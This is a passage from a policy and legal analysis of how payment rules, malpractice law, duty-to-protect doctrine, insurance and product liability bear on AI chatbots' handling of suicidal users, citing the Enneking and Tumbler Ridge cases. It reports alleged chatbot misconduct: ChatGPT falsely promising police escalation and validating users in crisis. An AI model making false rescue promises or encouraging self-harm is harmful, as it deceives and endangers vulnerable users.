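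CMS announced the final fee schedule for 2027 on 4 November 2026. The conversion factor falls 2.31%, from $33.40 to $32.63 (Kent, *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*). For a service worth 0.67 units, the cut is about 52 cents, which is unlikely to affect whether a clinician prescribes a device. The fact sheet on the July proposal lists no change to the digital mental health codes.

There appears to be no published national count of claims under the three codes. Use is probably low, because the FDA has authorised few digital mental health devices, the codes don't cover all of them, and pricing is regional. Peterson Center on Healthcare (2025), a non-profit that works on health costs, urged CMS to make a national coverage decision on prescription apps for anxiety and depression. Such a decision could also improve how these apps respond to a crisis, because Medicare sometimes covers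 a new treatment only while its makers collect specified data, and CMS could ask for data on missed crises and false alarms.

### ACCESS

Medicare mostly pays clinicians for each service, which rewards more visits and procedures. *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), from the health technology evaluator PHTI, argues that this holds back useful clinical AI and raises costs where providers adopt it. In July 2026 CMS began a ten-year test of an alternative called ACCESS, which pays organisations to manage chronic conditions and ties part of the payment to results. One of its four original tracks covers depression and anxiety. Companies in the FDA's TEMPO pilot offer their devices through ACCESS.

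To join ACCESS, an organisation must enrol in Medicare as a provider or supplier and appoint a physician as clinical director, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. It must also comply with state licensing rules, federal health privacy law and FDA requirements, except those the FDA has chosen not to enforce. Patients can join without a referral, but CMS may assign a small share to a control group. People in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover about half of all beneficiaries, aren't eligible.

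By April 2026, CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations into its ACCESS model, most of which had never served Medicare patients (CMS, 2026). Most of those in the depression and anxiety track had never done so either, according to the health news site DistilINFO. In September, CMS extended the model to more chronic conditions (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*).

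CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the payment terms through 2027. For depression or anxiety, an organisation can earn at most $180 per patient in the first year and $90 in a follow-on year. Of the $180, Medicare pays $144 and the patient owes $36, which the organisation may waive. CMS pays half of Medicare's share over the year and withholds the other $72 until it has seen the results. The organisation can earn the full amount if at least half of its patients meet all their targets.

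The targets use two standard questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. A patient who starts with a score of 10 or more must improve by at least 5 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. A patient who starts below 10 on either questionnaire must end below 10 on it. Each patient must also answer one question about how much they have changed overall, but any answer meets the requirement.

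### How suicide risk enters the score

ACCESS has no separate measure of suicide risk. The last of the PHQ-9's nine questions is about how often the patient has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Each question scores from 0 to 3, so suicidal thoughts can add at most 3 of the 27 points.

A patient might start treatment with a total score of 18, including 1 point for occasional suicidal thoughts. A year later, the patient sleeps and eats better and scores 13, but has suicidal thoughts nearly every day, which score 3 points. CMS would count the depression target as met because the total has fallen by 5 points.

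The reporting schedule also weakens the measure. For this track, an organisation can submit its final scores up to 180 days before the year ends, and a later decline doesn't undo the success. A patient who improved by the sixth month and became suicidal in the ninth would still count as a success. CMS does require new scores roughly every three months and uses them for monitoring and audits, so a patient's worsening should at least appear in the records.

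A death might not affect the results. CMS excludes patients who become ineligible during the year, which presumably includes those who die. But a patient who stops responding stays in the calculation and counts as a failure.

ACCESS may also discourage organisations from referring suicidal patients to outside psychiatrists. To prevent Medicare from paying twice, CMS can reduce an organisation's payment if too many of its patients start certain substitute services with other providers for the same condition. These services include psychiatric diagnostic evaluations, so an evaluation after such a referral could count against the organisation. The effect is probably small, because the penalty applies only beyond a threshold and the substitute services don't include emergency care. CMS could remove the problem by exempting evaluations that follow a recorded crisis.

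The programme's general safeguards are more promising than its measures. The clinical director is responsible for the quality of care, and CMS can remove an organisation that fails to meet safety standards. Organisations must send updates to the patient's referring or primary care clinician when treatment starts and ends, and at clinical milestones. That clinician can bill about $30 for reviewing an update, up to about $100 a year. If CMS named a suicidal crisis as one of the milestones and required immediate notice, these updates could carry a warning from the device to someone who knows the patient.

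Limbic, the company in the TEMPO pilot with an AI voice agent, has begun to sell its services on these terms. Its *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO* is aimed at accountable care organisations, groups of providers that share in the savings when their patients cost Medicare less. It offers to find and treat their patients with depression and anxiety, and suggests that they will have two years of "avoided acute use" to show by 2028. Emergency visits can fall because an organisation prevents crises or because it fails to send people who need to go, and counting visits alone wouldn't distinguish between the two.

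### What a user is worth

Companies will change a product to meet payers' conditions only if the payments justify the cost. The table compares annual income per user from several sources, before costs. It leaves out G0552 because that code has no national price.

| Source | Terms | Income per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| ACCESS, first year, full payment | Half of patients meet their targets; patients pay their share | $180 |
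| ACCESS, first year, worst case | Organisation waives the patient's share and loses everything CMS withheld | $72 |
| ACCESS, follow-on year | Full payment | $90 |
| Employer contract (hypothetical) | $2 per employee per month; one employee in ten uses the app | $240 |
| General-purpose chatbot | ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month | $240 |
| Wellness app | Subscription of about $70 a year, as Headspace has charged | $70 |

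The amount an employer pays per user depends almost entirely on how many employees use the app. If one employee in five used it, the developer would earn $120 per user, and if one in twenty did, $480. An employer that pays for every employee gives the developer little financial reason to encourage use. But the employer can write a crisis requirement into the contract, such as a line to a clinician who is available at night, without waiting for a regulator.

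A developer would also keep less of the ACCESS money than the table suggests. The same $180 has to cover the organisation's clinical director, staff and reports to CMS. According to ArentFox Schiff's *CMS ACCESS Model Update*, the organisation generally can't bill Medicare separately for overlapping care management in months when it receives ACCESS payments. A developer that only supplies software to a participating clinic would get part of what remained.

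Providers disagree about whether the rates are workable. Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* reports one behavioural health provider's view that they aren't, while Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* found digital health companies divided. This makes sense because a company that automates most of its care can operate on much less than a clinic can. If a counsellor costs $60 an hour (a hypothetical figure), $180 a year pays for three hours, or about three and a half minutes a week, with nothing left for other expenses.

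Staff read every message in the Therabot trial, and a company could hardly provide that supervision for $180 a year. The low rate therefore favours services with few staff, and the outcome measures would not show whether such a service responded well to a crisis at one in the morning.

For the maker of a wellness app, the ACCESS payment could still be tempting, since $180 is more than twice the price of a typical subscription. For the maker of a popular general-purpose chatbot, it isn't. If ACCESS enrolled a million patients for depression or anxiety and paid in full for all of them, the total would be $180 million a year. If one in twenty of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users paid $240 a year, OpenAI would receive $10.8 billion, or sixty times as much. (Both the million patients and the one in twenty are assumptions, but the conclusion would survive large errors in either.)

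OpenAI could still build a separate product for insurers if the income covered its cost. But the insurers' conditions would apply only to that product, and OpenAI would have no contractual reason to add the product's crisis features to the ordinary ChatGPT.

### Private insurers and Medicaid

FDA authorisation didn't bring earlier makers of prescription apps enough money. Pear Therapeutics won the first FDA authorisation for a prescription app, a treatment for substance use disorder, in 2017. Clinicians wrote more than 45,000 prescriptions for its products in 2022, but many patients never filled them and insurers refused to pay for many of the rest. Pear's revenue that year was only about $12.7 million, and it filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. Akili, which made a prescription video game for ADHD, moved to selling directly to consumers later that year.

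Private insurers usually decide what to cover through written medical policies. Several Blue Cross Blue Shield plans have classed prescription apps as investigational, which means they consider the evidence too weak to justify coverage. Highmark, a Pennsylvania insurer, adopted a policy in 2023 that covers some FDA-authorised apps. Under such policies, insurers typically check whether the FDA has authorised a product and whether it improves symptoms. A developer could meet both criteria with a trial that excluded suicidal patients.

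Private insurers may soon pay on terms similar to Medicare's. The health technology reporter Anuja Vaidya reports that Blue Shield of California, CVS Health, Humana, UnitedHealthcare and Cigna have pledged to adopt outcome-based payment aligned with ACCESS. To make this easier, CMS is offering them its billing codes, a model contract and its system for collecting results. Any weakness in the ACCESS measures could therefore affect millions of privately insured people, as could any crisis measure that CMS added.

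Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, covers many children and young adults, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do. States run it and have considerable freedom to decide what it covers. A few, including Oklahoma and Massachusetts, agreed to pay for Pear's addiction apps before the company failed. No state appears to have made payment depend on how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user.

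In November 2026, CMS issued a roadmap that proposes working with states to test other ways of paying for clinical AI in Medicaid (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *DEA telemedicine rule settles prescribing flap*). A state could use such a test to pay a developer more for answering crisis alerts quickly. Medicaid pays for much of the emergency and hospital care that follows a suicide attempt, so states would have a financial reason to want the alerts to work.

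### Germany's directory of apps

Germany has gone further than the United States in making payment depend on evidence. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe digital health applications (*digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*, or DiGA) from an official directory, and the statutory insurers, which cover about nine in ten residents, must pay for them. Mental health apps are the largest group in the directory.

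The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps to list. An app must be a certified medical device and meet standards for data protection and security. Its maker must also show, in a study comparing people who use the app with people who don't, that it has a medical benefit or improves how patients manage and receive treatment.

A company that has not yet proven its app's benefit can apply for a provisional listing, which normally lasts a year and can be extended to two. Insurers pay for the app while the company runs its study. If the study fails, BfArM can remove the app. The migraine app M-sense left the directory in 2022 after its maker failed to prove a benefit. A provisional listing resembles the TEMPO pilot but guarantees the company a payer and sets a firm deadline.

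German prices are higher than those in ACCESS. The maker sets the price for the first year and then negotiates with the insurers' national association. Deprexis, an interactive programme for depression, began at about €300 for 90 days and fell to €210. A German insurer pays more for three months of Deprexis than Medicare pays for a year of managing someone's depression. Since 2026, at least a fifth of the negotiated price has had to depend on results.

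Even so, a listing doesn't guarantee that a company will survive. Aidhere, which made the obesity app Zanadio, filed for insolvency in 2023 after an arbitration board cut the app's price by more than half. Demand has also grown slowly. By the end of 2024, patients had activated fewer than a million apps of all kinds, in a system that insures more than 70 million people.

The German scheme shows that a payer can persuade companies to run controlled trials of mental health apps, which makers of American consumer chatbots have had little commercial reason to do. It is less clear whether the scheme affects how apps respond to a crisis. Companies have to show a benefit for the condition the app treats, and makers of depression apps commonly advise acutely suicidal patients not to use them. Like Rejoyn, most of the listed apps use structured exercises instead of open conversation. Companies already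 have to satisfy BfArM before they are paid, so it could require a test of crisis responses for any app that holds open conversations.

### How much chatbot use payers reach

Insurers' and Medicare's payment rules apply to at most a tiny share of the conversations in which people now tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Of the four products in the test, only the prescribed device could qualify for Medicare's codes, and the FDA has not yet authorised a device like it.

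ACCESS reaches slightly further because it can include devices from the TEMPO pilot. If 100,000 patients talked to an AI agent through the programme, that would be about 0.4% of the roughly 27 million American adults who use chatbots for emotional support. Most of these patients would be over 65, while this use of chatbots is most common among adults under 30. None of these schemes covers a companion chatbot that plays a psychologist, and its maker doesn't need that coverage.

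The share could grow if the CMS roadmap takes effect. Bettelheim and Owens report that the roadmap proposes outcome-based payment for AI in prevention, screening and chronic disease management, and that the administration wants to expand ACCESS to primary care. The roadmap also calls for AI in clinical settings to meet a "better than today" standard of safety and effectiveness.

For a suicidal patient, the meaning of that standard depends on what the AI agent is compared with. An agent that names a hotline and alerts nobody might be better than having no one to talk to at night, but it would be much worse than a clinician on call. If CMS compared the agent with having no one, it could end up paying for crisis responses no better than those ChatGPT already gives.

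## Malpractice and the duty to protect

Malpractice law lets a patient or a bereaved family sue a professional over careless treatment. It already governs how therapists respond to suicidal patients, but it may not cover chatbots that people use as therapists. It applies only where a professional has taken on a patient, and most chatbot makers are careful to say they haven't. A related rule, the duty to protect, requires a therapist to act when a patient seriously threatens another person. Families and a Canadian province are now trying to hold OpenAI to a similar duty.

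### What the law expects of a therapist

To win a malpractice case, a plaintiff must prove a professional relationship, a standard of care, a breach of that standard, causation and harm. The relationship begins when the professional agrees to treat the patient. The standard of care is the conduct expected of a reasonable professional. *Chiles v. Salazar*, a post on Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog, quotes a draft summary of the law that describes the standard as the "care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers". Where legitimate schools of thought differ, courts judge a therapist by the standards of the therapist's own school. Therapists can therefore disagree about treatment, but those of every school learn to look for signs that a patient may harm themselves.

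A therapist whose patient mentions suicide should assess the danger, ask about any earlier attempts, and record the answers. If the patient can safely go home, the two draw up a safety plan, try to put weapons and medicines out of reach, and arrange to speak again soon. In a study of suicidal patients at veterans' emergency departments, about 3% of those who received a safety plan and follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour within six months, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care (Stanley and colleagues, 2018, *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care*). The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap. If the danger is immediate, the therapist should seek hospital admission, which in California can include an emergency hold of up to 72 hours against the patient's will.

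A therapist doesn't breach the standard of care just because a patient dies. A careful assessment that turned out to be wrong is a reasonable defence, but a therapist who never asked about suicide has very little defence. Even if the therapist breached the standard, the family must show that better care would probably have prevented the death. Courts long treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation, but they made an exception for professionals and hospitals whose job was to prevent it.

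### Whether the elements fit a chatbot

The relationship is the hardest element to establish. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help, partly because it worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering counsel. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that its product is more like a pastor than a psychologist. The comparison is imperfect because the pastors were not running a business with hundreds of millions of users, but a California trial court would have to distinguish *Nally* before it could find a professional duty.

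A companion chatbot that calls itself a psychologist is in a different position, because courts generally hold people who claim a professional's skill to the professional's standard, even if they have no licence. A family could argue that the same rule applies to a company whose character claims to have a licence. As with the therapy bans, the company could avoid most of this argument by dropping the title.

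The standard of care is also hard to apply because it depends on who counts as a "similar provider". If the similar providers are human therapists, a chatbot can't do everything they do. It can ask about a plan and help write down the names of people to call, but it can't examine anyone or admit them to hospital. If they are other chatbots, the industry sets its own standard. In an ordinary negligence case, a court can find a whole industry careless, as Judge Learned Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which concerned tugboats without working radios. Malpractice law defers much more to the profession's customs, so applying it to chatbots could protect their makers.

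Breach would often be easier to prove against a chatbot's maker than against a therapist, because there is a record of everything the chatbot said rather than just a therapist's notes. Causation would be as hard to prove as it is against a therapist. California's test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and Ayanian expects the answer to depend heavily on the facts of each case (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*). Harm raises no special problem, because a death or an injury is the same whoever contributed to it.

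Courts have limited malpractice claims to professionals partly because a program can't owe a duty, pay damages or lose a licence. Programmers can be sued, but they don't belong to a licensed profession with shared rules of practice. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court declined to create a tort of "computer malpractice" for a faulty business system, reasoning that technical complexity alone doesn't justify a higher duty. Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases have mostly brought other claims. One woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her stalker's delusions. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she asked the court to stop the chatbot from providing therapy, but her claims were for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition.

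### The clinician who uses an AI tool

Malpractice law clearly applies to the clinician who prescribes the fourth product in the test. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles* appears to leave malpractice suits intact, according to Notice & Comment. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

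A clinician who recommends a chatbot needs reasonable grounds to think it suits the patient, and a history of suicide attempts might make it unsuitable. The clinician must also obtain informed consent. Some states require doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would want to know, while others require what doctors customarily disclose. Under the first rule, a clinician who prescribes a chatbot for depression should almost certainly tell the patient whether anyone reads its messages at night.

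Supervision creates a different risk. If the adult's message triggers an alert at one in the morning, the clinician isn't careless merely for being asleep, but might be for leaving nobody to cover the alerts or for ignoring one until the next afternoon. A device that sends no alerts leaves less evidence that the clinician knew of the danger. A clinician who fears being sued could therefore prefer that device, even though it is less useful, at least until the profession regards alerts as normal practice.

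Some clinicians may also rely on an AI system's estimate of suicide risk. A low score would be a weak defense if the patient had just described a plan. Clinicians who overruled a high score would also be harder to defend in court, even if their decision had been sensible. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. Using AI this way is safe for doctors, but patients lose the benefit when it detects something their doctor missed.

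### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her that October.

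Her parents sued. American law doesn't usually require anyone to control another person's conduct, but it makes an exception for some special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient is one of them. A therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person, or who should determine it under professional standards, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

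States have since gone in different directions. California's legislature narrowed the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and a therapist can meet it by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), Washington's Supreme Court extended the duty to foreseeable victims the patient had never named. Texas's highest court refused to create a duty to warn in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), although Texas law permits therapists to report a threat. More than half the states require therapists to act in some circumstances, and most of the others leave the decision to the therapist.

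The duty to protect requires an exception to confidentiality. Federal health privacy law lets clinicians disclose what is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat. The law covers health providers and insurers, so it normally doesn't protect what someone types into a general-purpose chatbot.

The *Tarasoff* duty is to protect other people from the patient. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court declined to extend it to a psychiatrist who had not told a patient's parents that she was suicidal, though it accepted that the psychiatrist still had to take reasonable steps to prevent her death as part of treating her. The adult in the test threatens nobody else, so *Tarasoff* would not require the company to call anyone about that message, even if courts applied it to chatbots unchanged.

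### Whether a company owes a similar duty

Under *Tarasoff*, someone with a special relationship to a dangerous person may owe care to that person's victims. This is settled law in California. The argument for extending the duty to a company depends on three further claims, all disputed: that the company has such a relationship with its user, that it knew or should have known of a serious threat, and that a reasonable step such as calling the police would have reduced the danger.

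On the relationship, supporters can point out that users tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and that the company stores the conversations and can close the account. Opponents can cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which a federal appeals court found that a social network owed no duty to a user who died from drugs he had bought through another user. Colin Doyle, a law professor at LMU Loyola Law School, told CBC News that the legal system generally disfavours holding a company responsible for other people's independent actions. The company also has little control over the user, but Poddar's case weakens that objection, because he was an outpatient and his psychologist had little control over him either.

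The law requires a special relationship only when the complaint is that someone failed to help, so a plaintiff can avoid this requirement by showing that the chatbot made the danger worse. If a chatbot gave a user practical advice on an attack, for example, the complaint is about what the company's own product did. This route seems more promising for most plaintiffs because it doesn't require a judge to treat a subscriber as a therapy patient.

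What the company knew depends partly on its scale. OpenAI has more than a billion users, according to a statement from its executive Jason Kwon quoted by MobileSyrup. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 of them write about a killing they intend to commit, and a classifier catches 90% of those 1,000 but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers then dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 90% of the real ones, the police would receive 810 justified reports and about 1,000 mistaken ones. Calling the police on automated flags alone would be indefensible, but human review could make the reports useful.

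The false-alarm objection is therefore much stronger against a duty to detect threats than against a duty to act on threats reviewers have already judged serious. But a company with only the narrower duty could reduce its liability by employing fewer reviewers, since it would then know about fewer threats. *Tarasoff* addresses this problem by extending the duty to threats the therapist should have judged serious, but that judgement relies on professional standards, which chatbot companies don't have.

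Privacy law is less of an obstacle to reporting danger than companies sometimes suggest. The Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages, but it lets a provider tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A better privacy objection is that a mistaken report can send armed police to the home of a novelist or a frightened teenager. A duty that penalised companies only for failing to report would encourage more mistaken reports.

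The duty might also stop people from disclosing violent thoughts, and then neither the chatbot nor anyone else could respond.

### What duty-to-warn laws did to homicide

In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards tested whether this happened with therapists by comparing homicide rates across states that had adopted different laws at different times. He estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5%. He attributes the increase to violent patients avoiding therapy or keeping quiet in it, and to therapists avoiding patients who might make them liable.

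The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. A widely cited estimate by the psychiatric researcher Jeffrey Swanson attributes only about 4% of violence in the United States to serious mental illness. That doesn't rule out a 5% rise in homicides, because some violent patients have no serious mental illness, but such a rise would require many potential killers to have been in therapy, or about to start it, and to have changed their behaviour because of a legal rule. States also adopted these laws while homicide rates were changing sharply for other reasons, such as the crack epidemic, and Edwards's method works only if the states would otherwise have followed similar trends.

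The study is reasonable evidence that mandatory reporting doesn't necessarily save lives. It is weaker evidence about chatbots. Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session, but few people read a chatbot's privacy policy, so publicity about a single police visit might deter more users than any statute.

### The promise in *Enneking*

Joshua Enneking died by suicide in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His mother, Karen Enneking, is suing OpenAI. *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, one of her legal teams, describes an unusual allegation that ChatGPT had told Joshua the chat would be escalated for police intervention if he shared detailed, imminent plans for suicide. He allegedly spent hours giving it such details on the day he died, but nobody came.

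If the chatbot did say this, the statement was false, because its company was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time.

Under an old legal doctrine, someone who has no duty to protect another person can acquire one by undertaking to protect them. They are then usually liable for carelessness if it increases the risk of harm, or if the other person suffers harm by relying on them. In *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983), New York's highest court upheld a verdict for the family of a woman who had called an emergency line about a burglar. The operator told her that help was coming right away but sent the police to the wrong address, and the intruder killed her. She might have left the house if she hadn't been waiting for the police.

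The published list of claims in *Enneking* includes aiding and encouraging suicide, wrongful death, defective design and negligence, but not an assumed duty. The assumed-duty doctrine could still support the negligence claims, and the court wouldn't have to decide whether ChatGPT is a therapist.

OpenAI could argue that nobody at the company decided to make the promise, and a court might not count a model's invented sentence as an undertaking. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), however, a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false statement about refunds, though that case concerned a few hundred dollars and doesn't bind American courts. Some courts also require more than words, such as a first step towards helping. Enneking's lawyers would also have to show reliance, meaning that Joshua would have sought or accepted other help if the chatbot had told him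 that nobody was reading. The hours he spent describing his plans are evidence that he was waiting for someone, but they don't establish what he would have done otherwise.

A ruling for the family would give companies a reason to stop their chatbots from promising rescue. That change is easy to make and useful, since a user who knows that nobody is coming may call someone who can. But the ruling would give companies no reason to provide the rescue, and might discourage it. OpenAI tells users only that its Trusted Contact feature may notify the person they chose. A company that offers such a feature has taken on a task, and a careless review could make it liable where a competitor without the feature would not be.

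The case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco Superior Court, where the judge will also hear similar claims against OpenAI. Most of those claims depend on whether a chatbot is a defective product.

### British Columbia against OpenAI

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over her conversations, but she opened another. Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not told the police.

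The province sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) quotes the filing: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The province also alleges that ChatGPT had a history of validating users in crisis and producing content that its own rules prohibited. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the claims as unsafe design and negligence.

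British Columbia wants damages to help pay for Tumbler Ridge's recovery, including a new school. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Such an order would affect crisis behaviour more directly than damages would, because it could specify who reviews a flagged conversation and when they must call the police.

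A plaintiff could hardly hope for a stronger case on what the company knew. If the allegations are true, people at OpenAI had read the conversations and thought them serious enough to report, so the company can't blame a classifier or the number of its users for missing them. Kwon has said that OpenAI leaves the hardest decisions to human judgement, within set standards, to balance security against privacy. The province responds that the reviewers made the right decision and their superiors overruled them.

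The case for causation is weaker, because about eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and the police might have visited her and found no grounds to act, as the Berkeley police did with Poddar. It is also unclear whether a therapist with the same information would have been liable in California, since the conversations would have had to reveal a serious threat against reasonably identifiable victims. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, the lawyer Kyla Lee called the legal theory new and the obstacles real. American courts also often refuse to let governments recover the cost of public services from whoever made those services necessary.

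Victims and their families have filed dozens of similar suits in California. They include 30 complaints from people who were present at the shooting, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss many of the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun laws and schools (Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) quotes the motions). This list suggests that OpenAI may also argue, on the merits, that several institutions closer to the shooter failed to stop her. The families chose California partly because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering, according to the radio station GX94.

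The chat logs may soon help settle some of these questions. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of them be released on 8 December, but withheld those about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT at all. The judge said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. If the logs show that it helped her plan, the families could rely on what the chatbot did and would depend much less on the phone call that OpenAI didn't make.

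A court can only decide what OpenAI should have done about one user. The B.C. government (2026) has separately asked Canada's federal government for national rules with clear thresholds for reporting credible risks. Reviewers would then know in advance when to report a risk, and the rules could protect them when they reasonably decide not to.

### What insurers will cover

California courts consider several factors before creating a new duty of care, including whether insurance against the risk is available and affordable. Insurers have been becoming less willing to cover this risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, which normally covers a business for injuries to other people. The broadest excludes bodily injury arising from generative AI. The insurer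 W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors.

A chatbot company could be uninsured for a user's death even where no AI exclusion applies. Technology firms often buy insurance for errors in their services, but those policies commonly exclude bodily injury, while general liability policies commonly exclude professional services. A suicide after months of supportive conversation could therefore be covered by neither policy.

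A therapist's malpractice policy covers professional services, which may well include prescribing or supervising a digital tool. The insurer can add conditions, charge more or refuse cover. Notice & Comment makes this point about conversion therapy, and suggests that a few judgments and the insurers' response to them could have much the same effect as a law. The same could happen with AI. If an insurer refused to cover therapists who prescribe chatbots without an alert system, makers of prescribed chatbots would have to add one. An Illinois therapist who let AI treat patients in breach of the state's ban might have no cover, since policies often exclude unlawful acts.

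Insurers have changed medical practice before. In the 1980s Harvard's hospitals, with their malpractice insurer's support, adopted standards for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, and insurers elsewhere offered discounts to anaesthetists who followed similar rules. Anaesthetists could agree on what to monitor, and an insurer could check that the equipment was in the room. Insurers have no comparable standard for a good reply to a suicidal user. They could more easily require a staffed alert line, a record of response times or a test before each model update.

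Some specialist firms have begun to sell cover on terms like these. Armilla, which offers insurance against AI failures through Lloyd's of London, assesses the product first. The start-up AIUC ties its cover to an audited standard. Such terms could influence the maker of a wellness app, especially if employers demand proof of insurance before they sign a contract. They matter less to OpenAI, which can pay most claims itself. No insurer has publicly claimed that its terms changed how a chatbot responds to a crisis.

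The exclusions may even reduce safety at small companies. A large company without insurance has a reason to prevent mistakes because it must pay for them itself. A small one may go bankrupt after a judgment, leaving the family with nothing. It also has no insurer, the one outsider that might have insisted on a crisis protocol before the product went on sale.

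## The chatbot as a defective product

Families suing over a suicide have relied mainly on product liability law because, unlike malpractice law, it applies to anyone who makes or sells a product. Juries in these cases can read the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies after it gave a hotline number, and decide whether a better design would have prevented the death.

### Strict liability, negligence and warnings

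Under strict liability, a company must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product even if it took all reasonable care. Most states base the rule on section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law from the 1960s. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its design, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect if a flaw shared by every copy makes it unreasonably dangerous. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning.

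Chatbot suits mostly allege bad design and missing warnings. A plaintiff could try to argue that a harmful reply is instead a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle, because it departs from the company's own written policy. OpenAI found in October 2025 that 9% of GPT-5's replies departed from its policy on its hardest suicide and self-harm tests. But every user gets the same model, so a court would probably treat its tendency to fail as part of the design.

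To prove negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the company was careless. Families usually claim negligence as well as strict liability, partly because negligence doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is legally a product.

A company must also warn users about dangers they would not expect, if it knows or should know about them. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so it would now struggle to claim it didn't know about that risk. A notice in the chat window would cost almost nothing and might help a parent decide whether to allow the app, but it would do little for an adult who has already been talking to a companion chatbot every night for two months.

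The maker of the prescribed device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the clinician, who is supposed to pass the warning on. Federal law may also block some claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, preempts many state claims about a device's safety. 510(k) clearance generally doesn't, so a family could probably still sue over a device cleared that way.

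### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and in many states the plaintiff must describe a reasonable alternative design.

California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are, lets plaintiffs use either test. Its Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps families considerably, because the company holds most of the evidence about how it trained and tested the model.

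If a general-purpose chatbot answered the 1 a.m. message by encouraging the adult to die, a jury would hardly need an expert to find the response more dangerous than users expect. Users' expectations are less clear when a chatbot names a hotline and then gives clumsy advice. California courts reserve the consumer expectation test for products whose failures people can judge from everyday experience, so a judge would probably require the risk-benefit test in the second case.

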